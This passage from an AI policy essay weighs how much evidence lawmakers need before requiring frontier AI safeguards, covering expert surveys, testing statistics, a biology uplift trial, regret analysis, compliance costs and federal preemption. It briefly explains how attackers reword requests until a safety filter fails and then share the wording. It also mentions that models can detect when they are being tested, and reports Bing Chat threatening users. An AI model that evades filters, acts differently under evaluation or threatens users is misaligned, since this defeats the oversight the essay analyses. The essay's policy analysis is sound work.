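Expert agreement that includes the industry may reflect what the industry finds convenient. The 2023 survey gives this worry some support. Laboratory staff agreed with the statements more than anyone else, averaging 1.54 against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, and the gap was statistically significant. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues take this as a sign that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. But they had drawn some of the statements from what the companies were already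 doing or planning, so laboratory staff were partly approving their own employers' policies. Overlap between companies' published safety policies is also doubtful evidence of settled practice, because companies may copy one another or share an interest in leaving the same things out.

Laboratory staff were also less supportive of some of the measures that would constrain them. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development, against 1.9 for everyone else, and 0.5 on notifying a government before release, against 1.5 for academics. None of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant, but with 25 laboratory staff and 13 people in each of the other two groups, the survey could easily have missed a real one. Laboratory staff were, however, much more willing than the others to let researchers from rival companies inspect their models before release.

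Only six of the 76 respondents in 2024 worked in industry, and risk assessments and third-party audits still came near the top, so support for those measures does not depend on company employees. However, about 80% of the sample came from universities and non-profits, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that such people may worry more about AI and know less about what is practical. It therefore makes sense to look at each group separately and give most weight to agreement that runs against a group's interest. Third-party audits have this kind of support. All but one of the 51 respondents in 2023 supported them, so at least 24 of the 25 laboratory staff were willing to have outsiders check their employers' models.

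### Waiting for agreement

The other worry is that if a legislature waits for consensus, anyone who disagrees can block a rule, as carmakers could have done with airbags. Companies that oppose a rule also have a reason to prolong the disagreement.

If expert agreement is only one of five criteria, dissenting experts lose most of their power to veto a rule. Good evidence that a measure works, or little downside if it turns out not to, can justify a rule that a minority of experts opposes. Judging each layer of a requirement separately also helps, because a dispute about the pass mark is no reason to delay a duty to test. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues describe a simple path in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them and legislatures write them into law, but they add that these steps often happen in parallel.

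The objection still partly holds at the fourth layer. Without an agreed threshold, each company uses its own, so companies that like their current thresholds benefit from delay. A legislature can weaken this incentive to delay by letting a regulator set a provisional threshold that applies until experts agree on a better one. The provisional threshold might be badly wrong, so this works only if the regulator can change it quickly.

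No fixed percentage can define enough agreement. A simple majority would have approved 49 of the 50 statements in 2023, and a higher threshold would partly reward vague wording. A legislature would learn more by showing experts the clause it intends to enact and having them fill in the blanks separately. Twenty evaluators, for example, could each write down how many attempts a tester should make, with which tools, and what result should stop a release. If their answers are close, the legislature has a figure it can use. Otherwise, their reasons should show whether research could close the gap or whether they disagree about how much risk to accept.

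## How can a safeguard be shown to work before the catastrophe it is meant to prevent?

Experts can agree about a safeguard and still be wrong, so lawmakers also need evidence that it works. The usual way to get that evidence is to use the safeguard for a while and count the accidents. Car regulators could do this because crashes happened every day. But the number of AI catastrophes could stay at zero whether or not a safeguard works.

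### What a clean record proves

If a safeguard fails each test with probability *p*, regardless of how the other tests turn out, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce *n* tests without a failure less than 5% of the time, so the highest failure rate they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

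If a safeguard passes more than about 30 independent tests without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. A safeguard that passes 300 such tests could therefore still fail 1% of the time. Medical researchers use this calculation, called the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for those researchers, recommends also asking how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for the side effect, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

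The same reasoning applies to time. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). After *T* years without one, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T*, so three such years rule out only rates above about one a year. If the true rate were one every ten years, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would still be 74%.

A clean record is even weaker evidence about the safeguard itself. Suppose catastrophes would happen on average once in ten years without it and once in a hundred years with it. The chance of three clean years is then 74% if the safeguard is useless and 97% if it works. Someone who was 50% confident at the start that it works should be only 57% confident after those three years.

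*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes an observer with no prior opinion about a program. After the program has run for any period without failure, that observer should give even odds that it will run as long again. Even odds on a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without failure. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons, because a test of feasible length adds so little.

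In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see a single failure.

People tend to read more into a clean record than it supports. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites that record as one factor that led engineers to neglect safety warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successful flights rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

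### Why attackers break the arithmetic

To show that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs to run about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that the assessment of the safety protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power plant used a target of 1 in 10,000. For an AI safeguard such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a computer can send 30,000 test requests quickly. It is harder to ensure that the tests are independent and resemble the requests the filter will face in use.

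Attackers violate both conditions. Suppose a filter fails on one ordinary request in a million. A test of 30,000 randomly chosen requests would find no failures 97% of the time. But an attacker tries different wordings until one works and then reuses it, so the filter fails nearly every time he wants it to. If he posts the wording online, anyone who reads the post can get past the filter too.

An attacker can get through by persistence alone, even if he learns nothing from failed attempts. Butler and Finelli give the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of failure on each attempt. If a safeguard fails on average once in 10,000 attempts, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through.

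Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recounts a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each show up only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten times as many. An engineer who cares about ordinary users should therefore fix the rare faults last, but an attacker who finds one can trigger it immediately.

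Tests can also depend on one another without any attacker. If a developer writes 300 dangerous requests and rewords each one a hundred times, it has 30,000 tests. But if all the versions of a request tend to pass or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 300 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is about 1% rather than 0.01%.

Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate how often a system will fail in use. The same tests can do both if testers know how much more often they tried hard cases than users would, and adjust the results for the difference. Testers cannot make this adjustment for attackers, because nobody knows in advance what attackers will try. Zhao therefore treats claims about reliability as a complement to separate arguments about security.

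### Five substitutes, ranked

Lawmakers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. The table ranks five kinds by how much each can show, on its own, about whether a safeguard reduces harm.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled trial | How much an outcome changes when the safeguard is present | The effect on the catastrophe itself, since researchers must study a milder or earlier outcome |
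| 2 | Adversarial testing | That a safeguard fails, and how much effort it took to beat | That it will hold against a more skilled or patient attacker |
| 3 | Near misses | That a danger is real, and which protection stopped it | How common the danger is, unless people report nearly every case |
| 4 | Engineering argument | Why the safeguard should work, even in cases nobody has tested | That its assumptions hold for the real system |
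| 5 | Evidence from other industries | That a similar measure worked elsewhere | That the two settings are similar enough |

The ranking of evidence depends somewhat on the safeguard. Experience from other industries should rank higher for weight security than for a chatbot filter, because thieves who want model weights attack the same kinds of networks and employees as thieves who want other secrets.

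Controlled trials provide the strongest evidence because only they compare outcomes with and without a safeguard. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, a successful attack proves that this version of the safeguard can be broken, but a failed attack shows only that this team couldn't break it with the tools and time it had. A developer can learn more by having equally skilled teams attack the same model with the safeguard on and off. This is a small controlled trial, and the difference in the time the teams need directly measures what the safeguard adds.

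Near misses are useful because they happen more often than catastrophes. If four incidents a year got past every protection except the last, and the last one failed one time in fifty, a catastrophe would follow about once every twelve years. A few years without a catastrophe would not be enough to estimate that rate. A near miss such as the Hugging Face breach can also reveal a route to harm that a safeguard's designers had not considered. However, the estimate depends on knowing how often the last protection fails, and on companies disclosing their incidents. Casper and colleagues cite Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

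Engineering arguments work best for physical structures. A bridge built to carry twice its expected load will almost certainly carry the expected load, because the strain rises smoothly with the weight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. It can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of an obscure combination of conditions. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong.

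Developers often make an engineering argument for combining safeguards: two filters that each miss 1% of attacks will together miss only 1 in 10,000, provided they fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, so that one program could catch another's mistakes. Reliability improved, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because the programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two filters trained on similar examples of dangerous requests could easily miss the same attacks too.

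Evidence from other industries is weakest when there is no other evidence to support it. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows only that a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses should put its chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four successes out of four, that is 83%. Even this figure assumes that the new use resembles the old ones, and they know of no good way to measure that similarity for software.

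The older industries may also have less evidence to offer than outsiders suppose. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and found little hard evidence that the practices in software safety standards make a safe product more likely. Standards bodies had required stricter practices for more critical software, but nobody had systematically recorded how well those practices worked. An AI law could easily repeat this mistake by requiring a safeguard without requiring anyone to collect data on its results.

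Several kinds of evidence are better than one, but the gain can be modest. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, a good development process followed by a long test without failures justifies somewhat more confidence than either alone.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

One of the most careful experiments on AI risk so far is a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,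 and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made things worse, to 2.62.

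This result does not prove that the danger is small. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. It tested mid-2025 models with beginners who had four hours of training in using them, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders and had a representative on its advisory board, but the researchers say that funders had no authority over the design.

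The trial also ran the models without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. It therefore estimated how much help an unprotected model gives, but not how much of that help a classifier would remove. Measuring that would require another group using the same models with the classifiers on.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 6% of people succeeded with an unprotected model and a classifier cut that to 3%, researchers would need roughly 750 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula. That is about ten times the size of the groups in 2025. A trial that measured a more common outcome could be smaller. If the classifier brought success at growing cells back down from 69% to 55%, about 185 people in each group would be enough. But growing cells is far short of making a weapon, so the smaller trial would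 be weaker evidence that the classifier can prevent a catastrophe.

There is little direct evidence of how well safeguards work, and Ziosi and colleagues list the question among the field's open problems, as the previous section noted. In a foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes frameworks for managing AI risk as immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies nevertheless added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A legislature that required the same safeguards would be relying on no more proof of the danger than these companies did.

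### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between codifying too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma." The choice is hard because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. That evidence can also become outdated quickly. The biology trial finished in August 2025, and developers had already released newer models by the time the paper appeared six months later.

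Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes the dilemma worse. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release, and they fund or employ many of the people who do the research. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than subtle ones, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests spent years calling for more evidence to delay regulation.

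Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a duty to print nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules. They think the opposite is true of process rules, because duties to assess risks, keep records and report incidents produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures and consider the cost of the lightest, such as registering a model with the government, practically negligible.

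People who want proof before rules have a serious reply. Casper and colleagues quote several of them, including Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argues that governments should not go beyond existing regulation until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are no past data with which to calibrate estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, and that governments should not act on speculative estimates. This argument is strong because, if nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, a sufficiently frightening scenario can justify any rule, and no evidence could show that a rule had gone too far.

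Bad rules are hard to remove, especially after *State Farm*, so a government that writes a rule as an experiment might still be defending it ten years later. Process rules can fail too, because long risk assessments that no official has time to read produce little knowledge and perhaps false assurance.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Casper and colleagues criticise seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani for vague proposals and undisclosed industry ties. But the Bommasani group asks for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal". It also supports incident reporting and testing, though it doesn't say what regulators should do about either. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether companies would produce good evidence without being forced to. Casper and colleagues have the better case. They quote legal advice that warns firms against writing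 down the dangers of their products, since an opposing lawyer could later use the documents in court. A company that follows such advice will have little evidence to give a regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure.

Their argument gives much weaker support to strict limits on what developers can release. Such limits can do a lot of damage if they are wrong, and paperwork cannot provide the direct proof that opponents want, because the harm the limits are meant to prevent has never happened. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much indirect evidence is enough.

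### How much proof each layer needs

A rule is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If a safeguard costs *C* whether or not it works, prevents harm worth *B* when it works, and has a probability *q* of working, it is worth requiring when *qB* > *C*, so *q* must exceed *C*/*B*. For example, a safeguard that would prevent $100 million of expected harm if it worked needs more than a 1% chance of working if it costs $1 million, and more than a 50% chance if it costs $50 million. Lawmakers will rarely know these numbers precisely, but because the required confidence depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, one standard of proof should not apply to every layer of a requirement.

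A duty simply to do something, such as test a model before release or report serious incidents, needs the least evidence. If the duty imposes little burden and produces information, a plausible account of how it would help should be enough, provided there is no strong evidence against it. Demanding a controlled trial first would be a mistake, because such duties often make later trials possible.

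Deciding which dangers the required tests must cover takes evidence about the dangers more than about the safeguard. A legislature deciding whether tests must address biological weapons needs to know whether AI might plausibly help someone make one. The biology trial is relevant, but it cannot justify leaving biology out, since it would probably have missed even a substantial effect. Near misses are a good reason to add a danger to the list, but removing one should require a study large enough to have detected it.

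A law that names a particular filter or testing protocol forces companies to use it instead of the alternatives, so the method should have outperformed them in adversarial tests or trials. The results should come from more than one developer, and outsiders should be able to challenge them, as cement manufacturers could challenge the EPA's data. If the only evidence for a method is that it sounds sensible, it is safer for the law to state a principle.

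A pass mark needs the most proof, and lawmakers should not set one that no test can confirm. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is a cautionary example. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the figure excluded software faults. They later summarised the approach to certifying aircraft software, somewhat mockingly, as requiring a very low failure rate, admitting that nobody can prove it, and accepting some weaker evidence instead. They thought regulators could set a less demanding target for some systems and treat the remaining risk as a political decision. For an AI safeguard against accidental failures, a legislature could require a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which 3,000 independent tests without a failure would support, and openly accept the remaining risk. No number of random tests would justify such a figure against deliberate attackers, so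 the pass mark would have to specify how long a skilled team must try, and with what tools, without defeating the safeguard.

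## What does it cost to require the wrong safeguard?

Lawmakers will often have to act on limited evidence, so some of the safeguards they require will turn out not to work. Such a mistake costs little if the safeguard is a low-regret measure, as the third criterion requires. A no-regret measure has no net cost.

### Regret in climate policy and decision theory

Both terms became common in climate policy. In the 1990s, when governments disagreed about how much the planet would warm, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used "no regrets" for measures whose benefits, apart from limiting warming, cover their cost. The usual example is insulating a house, which can pay for itself through lower heating bills even if the climate never changes.

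Regret also has an exact meaning in decision theory, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result any available choice would have produced, given how things turned out. Savage's minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities, so it suits deep uncertainty, where experts do not know or cannot agree how likely the outcomes are. RAND, a US research institute, developed a method called robust decision-making for such cases. Analysts test a policy in thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it until it does tolerably well in most of those futures.

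An article in Lawfare applies a more cautious rule, called maximin, to AI. Under maximin, lawmakers choose the policy with the best worst case. The article describes a widely held view that this can justify precautionary regulation when a technology carries a real risk of catastrophe. The argument works if regulation is sure to reduce the risk. If the safeguard might be useless, the worst case is paying for regulation and suffering the catastrophe anyway, so maximin favours no regulation. Regret is a better guide here because it also counts the protection lawmakers give up by doing nothing.

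### What AI writers call low-regret

Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in response to AI company employees who had asked governments to "pace" frontier development. They think progress toward fully automated AI research is real, but they are unsure how dangerous it is and whether pacing would do more good than harm. They therefore looked for measures that impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely. They also wanted to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising the more cautious companies, or creating a regulator that could easily be misused.

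Many of the resulting proposals call for government action, such as giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. The proposed legal duties for companies are fairly light. Companies would have to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. Fist and Khan also want companies to publish much more about the science of AI progress, but they do not want the law to require it.

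Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes a related case for "optionality", meaning giving institutions tools that would be useful in many possible futures. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), is much more sceptical of the danger. They expect AI's economic and social effects to arrive slowly, as those of earlier technologies did. On that view, the main reason to require a safeguard is that it prevents ordinary harms. Incident reporting can do that, because a report about a leaked database is useful even if no model ever helps anyone build a weapon. The Bommasani group also supports incident reporting, though it wants strong evidence for heavier rules.

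Experts are less supportive of heavier duties when they have to consider feasibility. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a panel rated incentives to disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the most promising ways to change developers' behaviour, and put mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising. Its members grew more sceptical about feasibility as the exercise went on. Outside audits did much better in the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, which assumed competent oversight and ignored cost.

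### The price of a useless rule

The condition in the previous section, *qB* > *C*, weighed a safeguard's cost *C* against its benefit *B* and its probability *q* of working, but left out false assurance. Suppose that if the safeguard does not work, people who trusted it relax other precautions, which causes extra harm *F*. The rule is then worth having when

*qB* > *C* + (1 − *q*)*F*

Solving for *q* gives *q* > (*C* + *F*)/(*B* + *F*). The table uses a benefit of 10 and a compliance cost of 1, in any unit of money.

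| False-assurance cost *F* | Confidence needed that the safeguard works | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 3 |
| 8 | 50% | 9 |

The required confidence rises fivefold even though the safeguard and its compliance cost stay the same. So a cheap rule is not necessarily low-regret. An official certificate that cost nothing to issue, but led people to drop precautions worth 8, would still need a 44% chance of being informative to be worth requiring.

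Lawmakers who cannot put a number on *q* can choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. The regret is *C* + *F* if they require a useless safeguard and *B* − *C*, which is 9 here, if they fail to require a working one. This minimax regret method therefore favours the rule as long as *F* is below 8. With only two options and two outcomes, it gives the same answer as assuming the safeguard has an even chance of working, so it is less neutral about probabilities than it looks.

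False assurance is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and it depends on how outsiders interpret compliance. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives an example. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and xAI complies with a framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms. This does little harm if customers and officials read the framework and notice how thin it is, but more if they only check that it exists.

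### When waiting is worth more

The formula leaves out the option of waiting, which lawmakers often have. Waiting is valuable if they will learn something and could not easily undo a mistake. Suppose the safeguard has a 60% chance of working, its costs and benefits are spread evenly over ten years, and one year of research would settle whether it works. Lawmakers can adopt a permanent rule now, wait a year and adopt the rule only if the safeguard works, or adopt a rule now that they can drop after a year.

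| Choice | Expected value if *F* = 8 | Expected value if *F* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Rule now, with easy repeal after a year | 5.04 | 5.36 |

If false assurance is harmful, a permanent rule is much worse than waiting, even though it passes the basic test. Without false assurance, a permanent rule is slightly better than waiting. In both cases, the best choice is a rule that is easy to repeal.

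These figures assume that the year of research produces an answer. If lawmakers learned nothing from it, waiting would simply reduce the rule's value by a tenth, from 1.80 to 1.62 in the first column. That is a real possibility for AI safeguards, because companies hold much of the evidence and may produce it only when the law requires them to. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, also argues that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that delay has risks too. One of those risks is that governments will improvise, as the US government did in June 2026 when it restricted Anthropic's newest models using export-control powers that Congress had not designed for AI.

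An expiry date is the simplest way to make a rule easy to drop. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have ended its transparency and audit duties after three years (Samp, Tobey and colleagues 2026, *US Federal*). Supporters would then have had to persuade Congress to renew them. This reverses the burden under *State Farm*, which requires an agency to justify revoking a rule. But a good rule can lapse because Congress is busy, and a company that expects a duty to disappear has less reason to invest in meeting it well.

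### What compliance costs

Estimates of what frontier AI duties would cost a single developer are hard to find. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a different kind of estimate, by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies. He calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. The result depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also concerns state AI laws in general, so it can't be used to estimate what a testing or reporting duty would cost a handful of frontier developers.

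As a rough calculation with invented inputs, suppose a developer needs 20 full-time employees to write its framework, prepare reports and deal with auditors, at $500,000 each, and pays auditors another $5 million. Compliance would then cost $15 million a year. Most of this cost is fixed, so it would be trivial for the largest companies but could put a startup out of business. Legislators have therefore used size thresholds to exempt small companies from the expensive duties.

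The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, has three tiers. The table compares them with other thresholds, including those Anthropic (2026) proposed for federal law in its *Advanced AI Framework*.

| Law or proposal | Companies covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each model it deploys; report serious incidents |
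| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending | Risk tests, published reports, outside evaluation |
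| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million in computing to train the system, and at least $500 million earned from it in a year | Keep the ability to shut the system down |

A company at the bottom of the "large" tier spends about $333 million a year on AI, so the hypothetical $15 million would add about 4.5% to that. At the bottom of the "very large" tier it would add less than half a percent, although companies in that tier would also have to pay for the outside assessment.

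Thresholds also reduce protection. The FRONTIER Act applies its higher tiers only to companies that pass both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, and if it never deployed a model, it would have to do little beyond reporting incidents. Anthropic's proposal would cover it because passing either test is enough. The bill also lets the responsible official raise its thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic expects that developers may need less computing power over time to train a dangerous model. If so, the bill would cover a smaller share of the developers able to train one.

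### Costs that do not show up in a budget

The time specialists lose to compliance work may matter more than the money spent on their salaries. Fist and Khan report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technology for verifying how AI chips are used. If a law required such verification now and kept ten of them busy with paperwork, it would take a fifth of the field away from making the technology work. More money could not quickly fix this, because new specialists would need training first. The problem is smaller for duties that lawyers and ordinary security staff can handle, which is another reason to start with reporting.

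A rule can also keep a weak method in use. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a forum post that supports light regulation, raises the concern that a required evaluation gives companies a target to optimise for, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. If the law names a particular test, a company gets no regulatory credit for inventing a harder one. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by having an agency set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. Under the Act, an assessor can also lose its licence for using an outdated method.

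Industry groups tend to emphasise the burden on smaller firms. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in which Matt Schruers, a trade association's chief executive, argued that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. This argument is stronger against general AI laws than against frontier rules, which exempt small firms from the costly duties. Under frontier rules, it is stronger for companies that adapt someone else's model. The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training run and later modification toward its 10²⁶ threshold, so on one reading a small firm that fine-tuned a very large open model could become a "frontier developer" without doing much training itself, though the agency or Congress could fix that by adding one sentence.

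Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and the developer cannot switch off copies that run on other people's computers. A general duty to keep a shutdown capability would therefore in effect ban publishing the weights, whether or not legislators intended that. The Kill Switch bill limits this effect by covering only systems that earn a lot of money for the operator. Lawmakers who want to ban some open releases should say so and debate it, since the lost research and competition could easily be worth more than any compliance budget.

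### When a federal rule replaces state law

A weak federal rule does more damage if it also preempts (overrides) stronger state rules. Let *L* be the expected value of the state protection lost, which is lost whether or not the federal safeguard works. The condition for requiring the safeguard then becomes *qB* > *C* + (1 − *q*)*F* + *L*. With a benefit of 10, a compliance cost of 1 and harm from false assurance of 2, the required confidence *q* was 25% without preemption. If *L* is 3, the required confidence doubles to 50%.

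The draft Great American AI Act would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Bullock calls it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, and he particularly likes that it grants the power to issue detailed regulations, which Illinois's audit law does not. But he judged it "net-negative as written" because of the preemption clause. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how many state laws the courts would strike down. According to Saxena, Trahan's office expected the clause to cover a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophe.

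The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explained in *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* that states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary names California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to protect laws already in force. Of the four candidate safeguards, states would most clearly have lost the power to go further on incident reporting.

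Trahan's November version would instead set a floor and let stronger state laws stand. That would bring *L* close to zero, but somebody would have to decide which law is stronger, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. A state law that required faster reports but covered fewer kinds of incident would be hard to rank. A draft Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would have overridden state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

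Preemption also has benefits. A company would have one set of definitions to follow, and a federal agency can recruit expertise that a state capital probably can't. Bullock thinks replacing state frontier laws with equivalent federal ones would be a reasonable compromise. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Anthropic's framework both accept narrow preemption, but only if the federal law is strong. But preemption would stop states from trying something better, even if the federal law were equivalent to theirs. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, said of a three-year ban that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

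### Is anything truly no-regret?

The best candidates for legal requirements are duties that companies have their own reasons to fulfil. A developer that spent billions on a model wants to prevent theft of its weights, and any competent company investigates a serious accident. Sending the government a report on that investigation adds perhaps a few days' work. The report is useful if the danger is catastrophic and still fairly useful if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Anthropic, which would have to comply, has proposed a legal duty to report serious incidents within 15 days.

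Economists have objected to no-regret measures in climate policy on the grounds that a measure that pays for itself should not need to be required, and the same objection applies to AI safeguards. Companies may already be taking the measure, in which case requiring it costs almost nothing but changes very little. The forum post makes this criticism of compulsory safety frameworks, which it calls "only a minor win" because most frontier companies already publish one. If companies are not taking the measure, it may be because it costs them more than an outsider can see, in which case it is not free.

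AI companies can abandon safeguards they adopted voluntarily. ARI contends that all three leading developers have recently weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises. A rule that adds little burden while companies already take a precaution can become very valuable when competition gets fiercer, because it keeps one company from dropping the precaution and others from following. A company may also keep quiet about an embarrassing incident even when disclosure would place little burden on society as a whole, because the company bears the full burden while its rivals and the public get most of the benefit.

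This is a good defence of some mandates as low-regret, but not as no-regret. A rule that binds only when a company wants to do something else still burdens the company at that moment. Reports can leak, officials have to read them, and some false assurance is hard to avoid. The downside also depends on what Congress enacts alongside the duty. Requiring companies to report serious incidents could be low-regret under Trahan's floor, but a bad bargain in a bill that froze state law for three years in return.

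## Can an auditor check it, and does what can be checked protect anyone?

A company can ignore even a cheap and sensible duty if nobody can tell whether it complied. Checkability, the fourth criterion, depends on whether an auditor is trying to verify that a safeguard exists, that it operates as the company describes, or that it works. Verifying that it works takes the most money and access, and leaves auditors the most room to disagree.

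### Existence, operation and effect

An auditor can confirm that a filter blocking requests for help with biological weapons exists by reading its design document and checking the system's settings, and a second auditor who checked the same things would almost certainly agree. To confirm that the filter operates, the auditor needs months of logs from every product, and has to find out who could switch it off and how often somebody did. Only people who know how to attack such filters can find out whether it works. Someone then still has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough.

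| What the auditor verifies | Access needed | Effort | Where two auditors might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
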